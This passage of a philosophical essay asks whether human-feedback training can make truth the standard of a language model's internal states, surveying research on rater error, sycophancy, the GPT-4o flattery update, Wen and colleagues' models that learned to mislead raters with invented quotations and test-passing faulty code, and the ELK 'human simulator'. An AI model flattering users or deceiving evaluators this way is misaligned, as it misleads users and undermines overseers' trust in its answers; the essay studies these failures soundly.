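Where nearly all writers are right, pre-training and rewards for truth favour the same answers. This overlap helps with a problem for the fine-tuning argument. Fine-tuning may leave a state unchanged if the state already leads to correct answers, but if pre-training strengthened that state for its accuracy, it could already have truth as its standard. However, Hofweber and his co-authors can't use this solution without giving up premise 3.

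Shanahan doubts that fine-tuning changes much. He describes a fine-tuned model as still a model of human text, slightly skewed towards what raters approve of. In his example, a base model is equally likely to praise or insult an invented politician called Boris Frump, but fine-tuning leads it to call him "a well-known politician". He adds that developers could in principle get the same effect by adding enough suitable text to the pre-training data. He also says that, with an astronomical number of raters and enough time, developers could even produce something like a base model by rewarding random strings of tokens until sentences emerged.

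How slight the skew is depends on the training. If fine-tuning fully achieved its objective of high reward with a penalty for drift, the probability of an answer would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The base model's probabilities are still there, as Shanahan's description suggests, but the reward multiplies them. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, fine-tuning multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by *e*<sup>1/β</sup>. That is about 2.7 when β is 1, but about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Fine-tuning can therefore make a very large difference to which answers a model gives, even though it works on what the base model could already write.

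Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue, against Shanahan, that later training can change what a model is for. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but once children began playing with it, its makers added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem not to have changed the basic product to make it lubricate better. In their view, it is still just a water displacer. They think fine-tuned models are more like Play-Doh, because developers have optimised them to answer questions and give advice.

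This distinction shows why a thing doesn't acquire a function just by being useful for some purpose. Its development also has to respond to how well it serves that purpose. But pre-training can meet this condition too. If updates repeatedly adjusted Othello-GPT's states because accurate states led to better predictions, then those states are also more like Play-Doh than WD-40.

A difference of degree therefore doesn't separate all base models from all fine-tuned models. A base model's representation of where Paris is might have truth as its standard, while a fine-tuned model's representation of a medical question might not, if its accuracy never mattered in training. Human feedback could still contribute most where the training text is often wrong, but only if raters prefer true answers to popular mistakes.

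## What human raters reward in practice

Premise 4 of the fine-tuning argument is that human feedback training can reward truthful answers. Whether it does so often enough to shape a model's internal states depends on how raters behave.

A rater comparing two answers about the safe dose of a painkiller may not know the dose, or may have the leaflet but too little time to read it. She may trust one answer because it sounds more confident. If she already takes more than the safe dose, she may prefer the answer that tells her this is fine. Raters can therefore favor a false answer because they lack knowledge or time, are swayed by style, or want agreement. An hour with the leaflet would correct her ignorance, but she might still prefer the answer that approves of her dose.

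### InstructGPT and popular errors

Early results from InstructGPT partly support the premise. It made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, but improved less on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of 817 questions about popular misconceptions. In the benchmark's original tests, the best model, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark's automatic scoring had overstated the gains of their models trained by reinforcement learning.

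Raters can check a summary against its source text, but when they judge an answer to a question about broken mirrors, they usually have to rely on what they already believe. This may be why InstructGPT improved more at summarising than at answering such questions. The results don't establish this, because InstructGPT also learned from example answers that people had written.

Some later models became less truthful. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reported that models' accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average over the whole fine-tuning process, though it also calls the decline slight in a caption. Most of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains models on example answers before any ratings are used. Scores for finished models therefore mix the effects of the ratings with those of everything else in training, a problem that studying the ratings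 directly avoids.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected crowd-workers' judgements of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake or an unreasonable refusal to answer. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

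Factual errors lowered the quality ratings, but much less than refusals did, so truth mattered only a little to these raters. The comparison covers only the errors that other crowd-workers noticed, and they agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind.

Hosking and colleagues tested what crowd-workers miss by telling models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. They then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowd-workers overlooked factual errors in general, and they overlooked more when the writing was assertive. The cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than texts written without either instruction, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less, but crowd-workers thought they contained more.

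Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't prove that raters were rewarding the tone, since better answers may also sound more assured. The evidence is also limited because the "expert" checks came from the people who designed the experiment. But the mismatch over cautious texts is hard to explain unless tone affected what the crowd-workers believed was true.

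*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations were and how certain the model was internally. A rater who trusted answers because they sounded confident would have learned almost nothing from the tone about the model's certainty, let alone about whether the answers were right.

### Convincing falsehoods

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowd-workers without internet access judged each pair of answers, choosing between one that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that agreed persuasively. The crowd-workers weren't the user in the prompt, so the agreeing answer didn't flatter them, which makes it easier to study how their ignorance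 affected their choices.

Raters tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Anthropic's model Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. The false answers were also unusually polished, because Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 replies agreeing with the user for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Raters would seldom see such answers in ordinary work, although a model trained for a long time on their ratings might produce them more often.

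The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned about helpfulness from human comparisons, made similar mistakes. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the persuasive falsehood 45% of the time. When the correction was a bare denial, it chose the falsehood 95% of the time. Part of that preference may be reasonable, because a bare denial doesn't teach the user much.

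Sharma and colleagues then measured how these mistakes affect which answers get selected. They told a model to be sycophantic, had it write up to 4,096 answers about each misconception, and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer still agreed with the user about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred truthful answers would have reduced this to about 25%, presumably because some sets of answers contained nothing truthful.

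The reward model picked truthful answers more often when the researchers first added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. It still picked them less often than the ideal judge. The improvement required no new ratings, so the reward model had evidently learned more about truth from people's comparisons than its ordinary scores reflected. This is indirect evidence that asking for accuracy helps, since the request went to a reward model and not to human raters.

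### Three minutes to check a story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how often a model was right with how often people thought it was right, before and after human feedback training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests.

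The raters judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after training. They were paid more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They trained another with a reward model based on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages.

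| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses these results. With the task-specific reward model, the raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

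The raters were still trying, but they lacked time. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The reading questions were within human ability, because the official answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

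After training, the model's false arguments were harder to catch. Before, it might begin by defending answer A and finish by defending answer B, but now it argued consistently for the wrong answer and backed it up with invented quotations and statistics. Its faulty programs became harder to read but more likely to pass the few simple tests a rater had time to write. One program passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The version written before training had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

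Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward given only for correct answers or for programs that passed all the tests. Correctness rose, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the original rewards. The difference suggests that those original rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, made the models misleading.

In the programming task, however, the training used no human ratings. Wen and colleagues had too few to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, after noticing that people mostly relied on simple tests. This reward matched people's verdicts better than true correctness did, but real ratings might have taught the model something different.

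### A reward model that couldn't read the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection to the reading results. They examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the story, so the models could reward an argument about it only for sounding right.

The model in training also usually lacked the information it needed. The code cut the stories so short that GPT-4o estimated 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. It could still learn to write arguments that scored well, even though it couldn't learn to find the right answer.

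They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, gave both models the full story and switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a response from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model because real raters can't check a long text in limited time. But people can check some of a text in three minutes, and the raters in their own study had the passage. A reward model without the story is more like a rater with no time to read it. They also say that developers with little computing power often shorten texts in this way. That may be true, but few developers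 would choose to train a model on questions it had no means of answering.

The critique doesn't overturn the study's finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the study or test the task-specific reward model. They question whether ordinary human feedback training produces such models. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they don't think this experiment shows how strong that incentive is when developers use paid raters and a sound set-up.

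The repaired experiment is encouraging for premise 4. The general reward model was trained on ordinary people's votes, and training against it made the model much more accurate once the relevant text was available. This result and InstructGPT's summaries suggest that human preferences favour true answers when the judge can compare an answer with its source. But the test with shortened stories removed the text for both the reward model and the model in training, so it doesn't show which model's access to the text mattered more.

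At the opposite extreme, researchers in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded small Qwen3 models only for changing the beliefs of a simulated listener. On one set of test cases with a stubborn listener, a model went from about one invented claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. This reward is somewhat like the one given by a human rater who can't check anything, although the listener here was another program and nobody would use such a reward to build a truthful assistant.

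### The wish for agreement

Even raters who know the correct answer may prefer a different one. Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted which answer people had preferred 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

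Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. Neither dominated the ratings, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, however, as when the user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge both how agreeable an answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied this method to three collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points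 for Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 for Community Alignment, a five-country dataset designed to study differences in values.

The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as for correct factual claims. For mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters, who pick a favourite answer on a public website, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. People in Community Alignment, who weigh answers in a study of values, favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters explain part of this difference. The datasets also contain different conversations, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instructions. The results also depend on the language model's judgements, which matched the majority of human judges on about 92% of the examples in a test.

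Small gaps like these can grow during training. Suppose that raters prefer answer *A* to answer *B* with probability *p*. If the reward model learns this preference exactly and training fully achieves its objective, the odds of the two answers become

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where β is again the price of drift. Say the model is equally likely to give either answer at first, 55% of raters prefer the flattering falsehood *A* to the truth *B*, and β is 0.1. The ratio 0.55/0.45 is about 1.22, and its tenth power is about 7.4, so the trained model gives the flattering answer 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines this kind of growth, measuring sycophancy as how often a model agrees when a prompt implies something false.

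By the same formula, if 55% of raters had preferred the true answer, the trained model would have given it 88% of the time. On these assumptions, training can strongly favour true answers even if raters aren't very reliable, as long as a majority prefers the true answer to the question at hand. Where a majority prefers a falsehood, more ratings of the same kind make things worse. Real reward models generalise from one question to another, so if raters rightly reward agreement with correct claims, the trained model may also learn to agree with mistaken ones.

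### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product involved user ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it had become too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In its 29 April statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

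In a second account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it thought the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". A later summary, *OpenAI GPT-4o sycophancy incident traced to user-feedback reward signal* (2026), adds that the primary signal had been limiting sycophancy and that users' feedback favoured more agreeable answers.

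Unlike paid raters, who usually judge answers to other people's questions, these users judge answers to their own. A user who has just described a family quarrel is rating what the model said about her, and she can press thumbs-up without checking anything. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish the two groups, and regard training on users' feedback as the case where incentives to mislead have already appeared in real products.

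The final checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward, because a test of what people like won't detect flattery if they like it. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but that the favourable results from users persuaded the company to go ahead.

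It is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thought that together they might have contributed to the sycophancy.

### Sycophancy before the ratings

If ratings were the main source of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a version from each stage of training.

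In the first of three tests, the model answered questions in mathematics and medicine, and a simulated user then objected with increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score was how often the model gave up correct answers for incorrect ones. The second test measured how often a model took the user's side in politics, philosophy and research on language technology, with 50% as the neutral score. The third measured flattery in personal advice, such as comforting someone who had behaved badly or accepting a doubtful assumption. The table gives each model's scores after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and on release.

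| Model | Gave up correct answers (%) | Sided with the user (%) | Flattered in advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6 | 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 | 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 | 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In the other five, it fell or stayed the same. Most of the sycophancy was present before any fine-tuning, when the three models took the user's side about 72% of the time, perhaps because people who describe their politics in writing often go on to express views that match.

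The largest late increase came from a stage that didn't use ratings. After preference training, OLMo 3's developers trained it on tasks with checkable answers, and the rate at which it sided with the user rose by 11.7 points. Rewarding a model for correct answers on such tasks evidently doesn't stop it from deferring to users on matters of opinion.

Sycophancy can also depend on the information a model has about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points when they inserted a profile of the user just before a question. Nobody retrained the models, so new ratings can't have caused the increase, though earlier training may have made the models responsive to such profiles.

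These results make it harder to blame raters for every sycophantic answer, but they don't show that raters prefer the truth. Preference training also did little to remove existing sycophancy, though it should have if raters had consistently penalised it. Sharma and colleagues observed the same in Claude 2, which was sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning and became more so in some respects.

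The three open models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and larger commercial models may behave differently. Ratings may also have affected the three open models indirectly, because much of the text for their supervised fine-tuning came from more powerful models, which had gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace that influence without the more powerful models' training recipes.

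## Whether fallible ratings can still make truth the goal

Suppose a rater prefers the answer "Canberra" to "Sydney" when a model is asked for the capital of Australia. The answer she chooses is true, but it also matches what she already believed, sounds more plausible, and mentions the city where she grew up, which she likes to see. Her choice rewards an answer with all four features, so we can't tell from it which of them the model's internal states are now supposed to help achieve.

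Premise 5 of the fine-tuning argument can apply to the model's internal states if the target of training is truth. But if the target is agreeing with the rater, sounding plausible, or pleasing her, a state that leads to a false answer may be doing what training selected it to do. Experiments on raters show that these targets sometimes favor different answers, for instance when confident wording hides an error. In most comparisons they favor the same answer, and training has to use both kinds of comparison.

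### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a small moving pellet, because a certain state in its brain responds to any small, dark, moving thing. Where frogs evolved, nearly all such things were edible insects, so natural selection favoured the ability to catch them and the ability to catch food together. According to historical theories, the brain state got its function from this selection, but that leaves open whether its function is to detect food or to detect small, dark, moving things.

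Ruth Millikan's answer depends on how the rest of the frog uses the state. The state makes the tongue shoot out, which helped earlier frogs survive only when it brought in food. On her view, the state represents frog food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

The philosopher Karen Neander looked instead at how the frog produces the state. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrition. Its visual system helped it survive by responding to things that were small, dark and moving, and biologists explain how the system works in those terms. So on her view the state represents something small, dark and moving, and the frog is right about the pellet even though it can't digest it. If a frog with a damaged visual system snapped at something large and motionless, it would be misrepresenting that object.

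Applying Millikan's approach to human feedback training means asking why a model's answers earned reward. The comparison with frogs then counts against the fine-tuning argument, because a pellet never nourished a frog, whereas a convincing falsehood earns a model as much reward as a truth does. Where raters are regularly fooled, answers earn reward because they convince the raters.

Neander's approach focuses on what the model's internal mechanisms respond to. One mechanism might respond to information about Australia learned from the training text, and another to how authoritative an answer sounds. Either could produce the answer "Canberra", and nobody can tell from the rater's choice which one did.

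### A thousand comparisons

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. Raters can check 800 pairs, and they choose the true answer in each. They can't check the other 200, so they choose the more plausible answer, which is false in 150 of them.

A reward model might learn the rule "prefer the true answer". This rule fits 850 of the 1,000 pairs, made up of the 800 checked pairs and the 50 unchecked pairs where the plausible answer was true. Alternatively, it might learn "prefer the answer that raters will find more plausible after any checks they can make". This rule fits all 1,000 pairs, because in the checked pairs raters find the true answer more plausible.

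The difference matters because the reward model is trained to predict what raters choose. A model that tracked only truth could do no better than give the true answer a probability of 0.85 in every pair, for an average loss of about 0.42, whereas one that tracked plausibility perfectly could reduce its loss almost to zero.

Now suppose that the raters toss a coin whenever they can't check. Truth then fits about 900 of the choices, and no rule that a model could carry over to new pairs would do better, because nothing in the answers predicts how a coin will land. This remains so even if the raters have to toss a coin for 400 pairs and end up choosing more false answers than in the original example:

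| Pairs that raters can't check | How they choose | False answers chosen | Choices that fit truth | Choices that fit plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | The more plausible answer | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| 200 | Coin toss | About 100 | About 900 | About 900 |
| 400 | Coin toss | About 200 | About 800 | About 800 |

Systematic errors therefore matter more than random ones. Carelessness and misclicks make the data noisier but don't favour a target other than truth. If raters share a misconception or tend to overrate confident prose, a model can learn that pattern.

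A systematic error may still be too rare to have much effect. If raters chose the true answer in 990 pairs they could check and a plausible falsehood in the other 10, a rule of choosing the more plausible answer would match only 10 more of their choices than a rule of choosing the true one. If the plausibility rule were much harder to learn, those 10 choices might not be enough for a model to learn it. But it may not be harder, since pre-training has already taught the model a lot about what people find convincing.

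The coin tosses also give limited reassurance, because plausibility and truth fit the choices equally well. Random errors aren't evidence against truth as the rule, but removing them wouldn't make it the only rule that fits.

### Reporting what is so, or what a person would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera in the vault will show if the AI takes certain actions. Some of those actions might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. To predict the picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal states. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses those states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

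They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to judge with confidence. One reporter that would do well is a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. Another is a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. If a thief tampers with the camera in a way nobody could notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there.

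When people label every training scene correctly, the translator and the simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. When people make a systematic mistake, the simulator reproduces it and gets a lower loss than the translator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about language models, that even error-free training answers don't favor telling the truth over telling people what they think is true. Asking the model whether it is honest doesn't help, because a model that says what people expect to hear can also say yes.

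Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about handling mistaken labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, or train a second AI to point out how the person might be wrong. They could also find the few examples that push training most strongly toward the simulator and relabel them more carefully. But the standard is demanding. If training a direct translator takes 10,000 examples, developers can safely tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000, whereas the raters that Wen and colleagues tested were wrong more than 30% of the time.

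They consider the tie between the two reporters the more fundamental difficulty because it would remain even if the labels were perfect. They want a method that would work in the worst case, so it is enough that training *could* produce a human simulator, and they don't show that it usually would. Simulating a person may be more complicated than reporting what the system has already worked out, in which case training might favour the translator. But a language model could reuse what it learned about people in pre-training, which would make the simulator easier to learn.

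A human simulator might also have beliefs, though not the ones its answers express. Suppose a model contains a state that represents that most people think Sydney is the capital of Australia. If people don't think so, the state will lead to answers that raters reject, and it will have failed at what training selected it for. On historical theories, such a state could have truth as its standard, but it would be about people's opinions, not about Australia. So it might still be true that a fine-tuned model can have beliefs, but someone who reads "The capital is Sydney" would be wrong to think that the model believes it.

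Even a simulator needs some facts about the world. To predict the verdict of a rater who will look up the capital, a model has to register what she will find. Tracking the truth is a good way to predict raters' choices in the 800 pairs they can check, so a state that tracks the truth could acquire truth as its standard even though the reward is for the raters' approval. But Hofweber and his co-authors can't rely on this argument, because allowing truth to be a means to reward would give base models a similar claim to beliefs.

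### Working backwards from what the rater believed

Raters who choose a falsehood often do so because they want the truth and think they have found it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that developers could use this to interpret ratings better. They mention a 2017 experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People judging from video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to be holding it.

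Ordinary training rewards what the hand actually did, which was hover in front of the ball. But if the developers knew that the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, they could treat her approval as evidence that she values grasping, and reward the hand for grasping instead.

Lang and Forré put this in terms of features that a person cares about. Let *R*(ω) be how much she values a feature ω. Her actual rating, *G*<sub>believed</sub>, depends on how strongly she *believes* each feature is present, written ε(ω). The rating she would give if she saw everything correctly, *G*<sub>true</sub>, depends on how strongly each feature really *is* present, written λ(ω):

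$$G_{\text{believed}} = \sum_{\omega} \varepsilon(\omega) R(\omega) \qquad\qquad G_{\text{true}} = \sum_{\omega} \lambda(\omega) R(\omega)$$

Both formulas contain the same values *R*, so developers who know what the rater believed can work out *R* from her ratings, then use it to score what really happened.

Suppose a rater cares only about truth and clarity. She gives 3 points to an answer she thinks is true and clear, and 1 point to one she thinks is clear but false. Clarity is therefore worth 1 point to her, and truth is worth 2. If the first answer was actually false, it deserved 1 point by her own standards, but ordinary training would give it 3.

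Sometimes the ratings leave *R* undetermined. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer rates four pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw she doesn't notice. Since she never thinks she is looking at a flaw, her ratings contain no information about how much she minds flaws. A reward that favoured flaws would fit her ratings equally well. The problem disappears if she rates a fifth piece of code and notices its flaw, even if she still misses the earlier one. So developers can learn from fallible raters that they want true answers, but only if the raters recognise some falsehoods and the developers know which ones they missed.

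The second requirement is hard to meet. Lang and Forré accept that nobody could model a person's beliefs exactly, and tentatively propose using large AI models to build an approximation. Their theoretical paper doesn't test this on real ratings. An approximation would also have to cover what raters believe about the system they are training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who wrongly thinks the car will drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road. In their experiment, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences.

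Standard human feedback training does not correct for raters' beliefs. Lang and Forré's proposal gives reason to think that fallible ratings could make truth the target if developers added something to the method that Hofweber and his co-authors describe.

### Children also learn from fallible teachers

It may seem unfair to hold models to this standard, because children also learn from people who make mistakes. A child can't check most of what she hears about dinosaurs, and her parents praise the answers they think are right. If learning from fallible teachers prevented a learner's states from having truth as their standard, she would have no beliefs about dinosaurs, which is absurd.

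Hofweber and colleagues' comparison with perception works similarly. "It is sunny" and "it looks sunny" fit nearly all of a person's visual experience equally well, yet she can believe that it is sunny. If appearances can connect people to the truth closely enough for belief, perhaps raters' opinions can do the same for a model.

The best answer is that people also act on their beliefs, and false beliefs get them into trouble. A boy's parents may find it plausible that the ice on a pond is safe and tell him so, but he learns otherwise when it breaks under him. Likewise, a stick in water looks bent, but someone who runs a hand along it can feel that it is straight. In such cases a plausible belief is false, and people can find that out through experience.

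In each of the 150 pairs where the raters chose a falsehood, their choice favours plausibility. A model that calls the ice safe gets its reward as soon as a rater agrees, even if nobody has tested the ice. If a user later walks on the pond, the outcome won't affect the model's weights unless the company learns of it and trains the model on it.

Defenders of the comparison could reply that people never test many of their beliefs in this way. For example, nobody has been harmed by placing a dinosaur in the wrong geological period. Beliefs about dinosaurs presumably have truth as their standard because they come from a general capacity for learning, which experience has corrected in other cases. A model might also have such a capacity, and raters can correct it in the 800 pairs they can check.

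This reply is partly convincing, especially since raters pass on corrections they have received themselves. A rater who once fell through thin ice will probably mark down an answer that calls it safe. But the checked pairs don't separate the target of truth from the target of plausibility to raters, because the same answer meets both. A person's experience includes at least some cases where the two differ and truth is favoured. For the comparison with children to succeed, a model's training would need to include such cases too.

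### Perception and carefully chosen text

Hofweber and colleagues propose perception, for example through a camera, as one possible route to belief. They assume that perception is generally accurate, or at least that it has the function of being accurate.

A camera isn't enough by itself, however. If developers train a model to write captions and reward the ones that raters like, the model gets new information, but the reward has the same weakness as before. The robot hand's evaluators were looking through a camera when they made their mistake. It would help more if errors about the scene had consequences that didn't depend on raters. Suppose a robot predicts that a cup will stay on a sloping shelf, and training penalises it when the cup slides off. The penalty then corrects the robot's picture of the shelf, regardless of what anyone watching expected.

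Perception could also help a model meet a different requirement. On Shah and Velleman's account, a belief responds to evidence, and a camera would keep giving the model new evidence after training. Whether its states respond to that evidence in the right way would still depend on how developers trained it.

The other proposal from Hofweber and colleagues is to pre-train a model on text that developers have chosen because it is true. But choosing sentences for their truth is a kind of rating. If the editors of an encyclopedia all accept the wrong date for a battle, the error goes into the training text, which then fits "what the editors accept" better than "what is true". The usual pre-training loss would still reward the model for matching the editors' wording, too.

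Careful editing still has advantages over rating. Editors can spend weeks on a question, consult sources and correct one another, while a rater may have only a few minutes. In the example of 1,000 pairs, good editors might reduce the 150 systematic errors to 15. What seems plausible to the editors would still fit the pairs best, but it would differ from the truth much less often.

Another way to avoid relying on raters is to base the reward on a model's internal states. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, Macijauskas (2023) used probes that predicted from a model's activations whether an answer to a yes-or-no question was correct, then used those predictions to reward a second model. Early attempts with GPT-2 XL failed, but Vicuna models became more accurate on the target questions without losing general ability. The method didn't need a new set of human preferences,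 although some of the probes were trained on existing labelled answers.

The same ambiguity could affect a probe. Christiano and colleagues warn that researchers looking for a part of a network that represents whether the diamond is there might find a part that represents whether a *person would think* it is. Similarly, a probe for truth might instead detect what people generally accept, and a reward based on it would then favour popular errors.

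### Rewards checked against the world

Rewards checked against the world are a more direct source of the missing cases, in which truth and plausibility differ. An arithmetic checker rewards correct answers and gives no reward for convincing wrong ones, just as a pellet gives a hungry frog no food.

For factual questions, developers can compare a model's answers with reference answers. But if they reward only correct answers, they teach the model to guess, since a guess might be right and "I don't know" never counts as correct. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for admitting that it doesn't know and −1 for a wrong answer.

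Their training method compares several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage, which determines whether it becomes more or less probable, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model answers a question twice, once wrongly and once with "I don't know". TruthRL scores the wrong answer −1 and the admission 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −1 and the admission gets +1. If both responses had scored −1, neither would be better than the average and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. Now suppose the model answers another question correctly twice and says "I don't know" once. The admission still scores 0, but its advantage is about −1.4. The same rewards therefore push the model to admit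 ignorance where it tends to be wrong and to answer where it tends to be right.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, on questions from a benchmark called CRAG. They compared TruthRL with other methods, including one based on the human feedback training used for InstructGPT. The table gives results on CRAG when the models also received documents from a search:

| Method | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Didn't answer (%) |
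|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Trained to copy reference answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Human feedback method | 52.7 | 39.7 | 7.6 |
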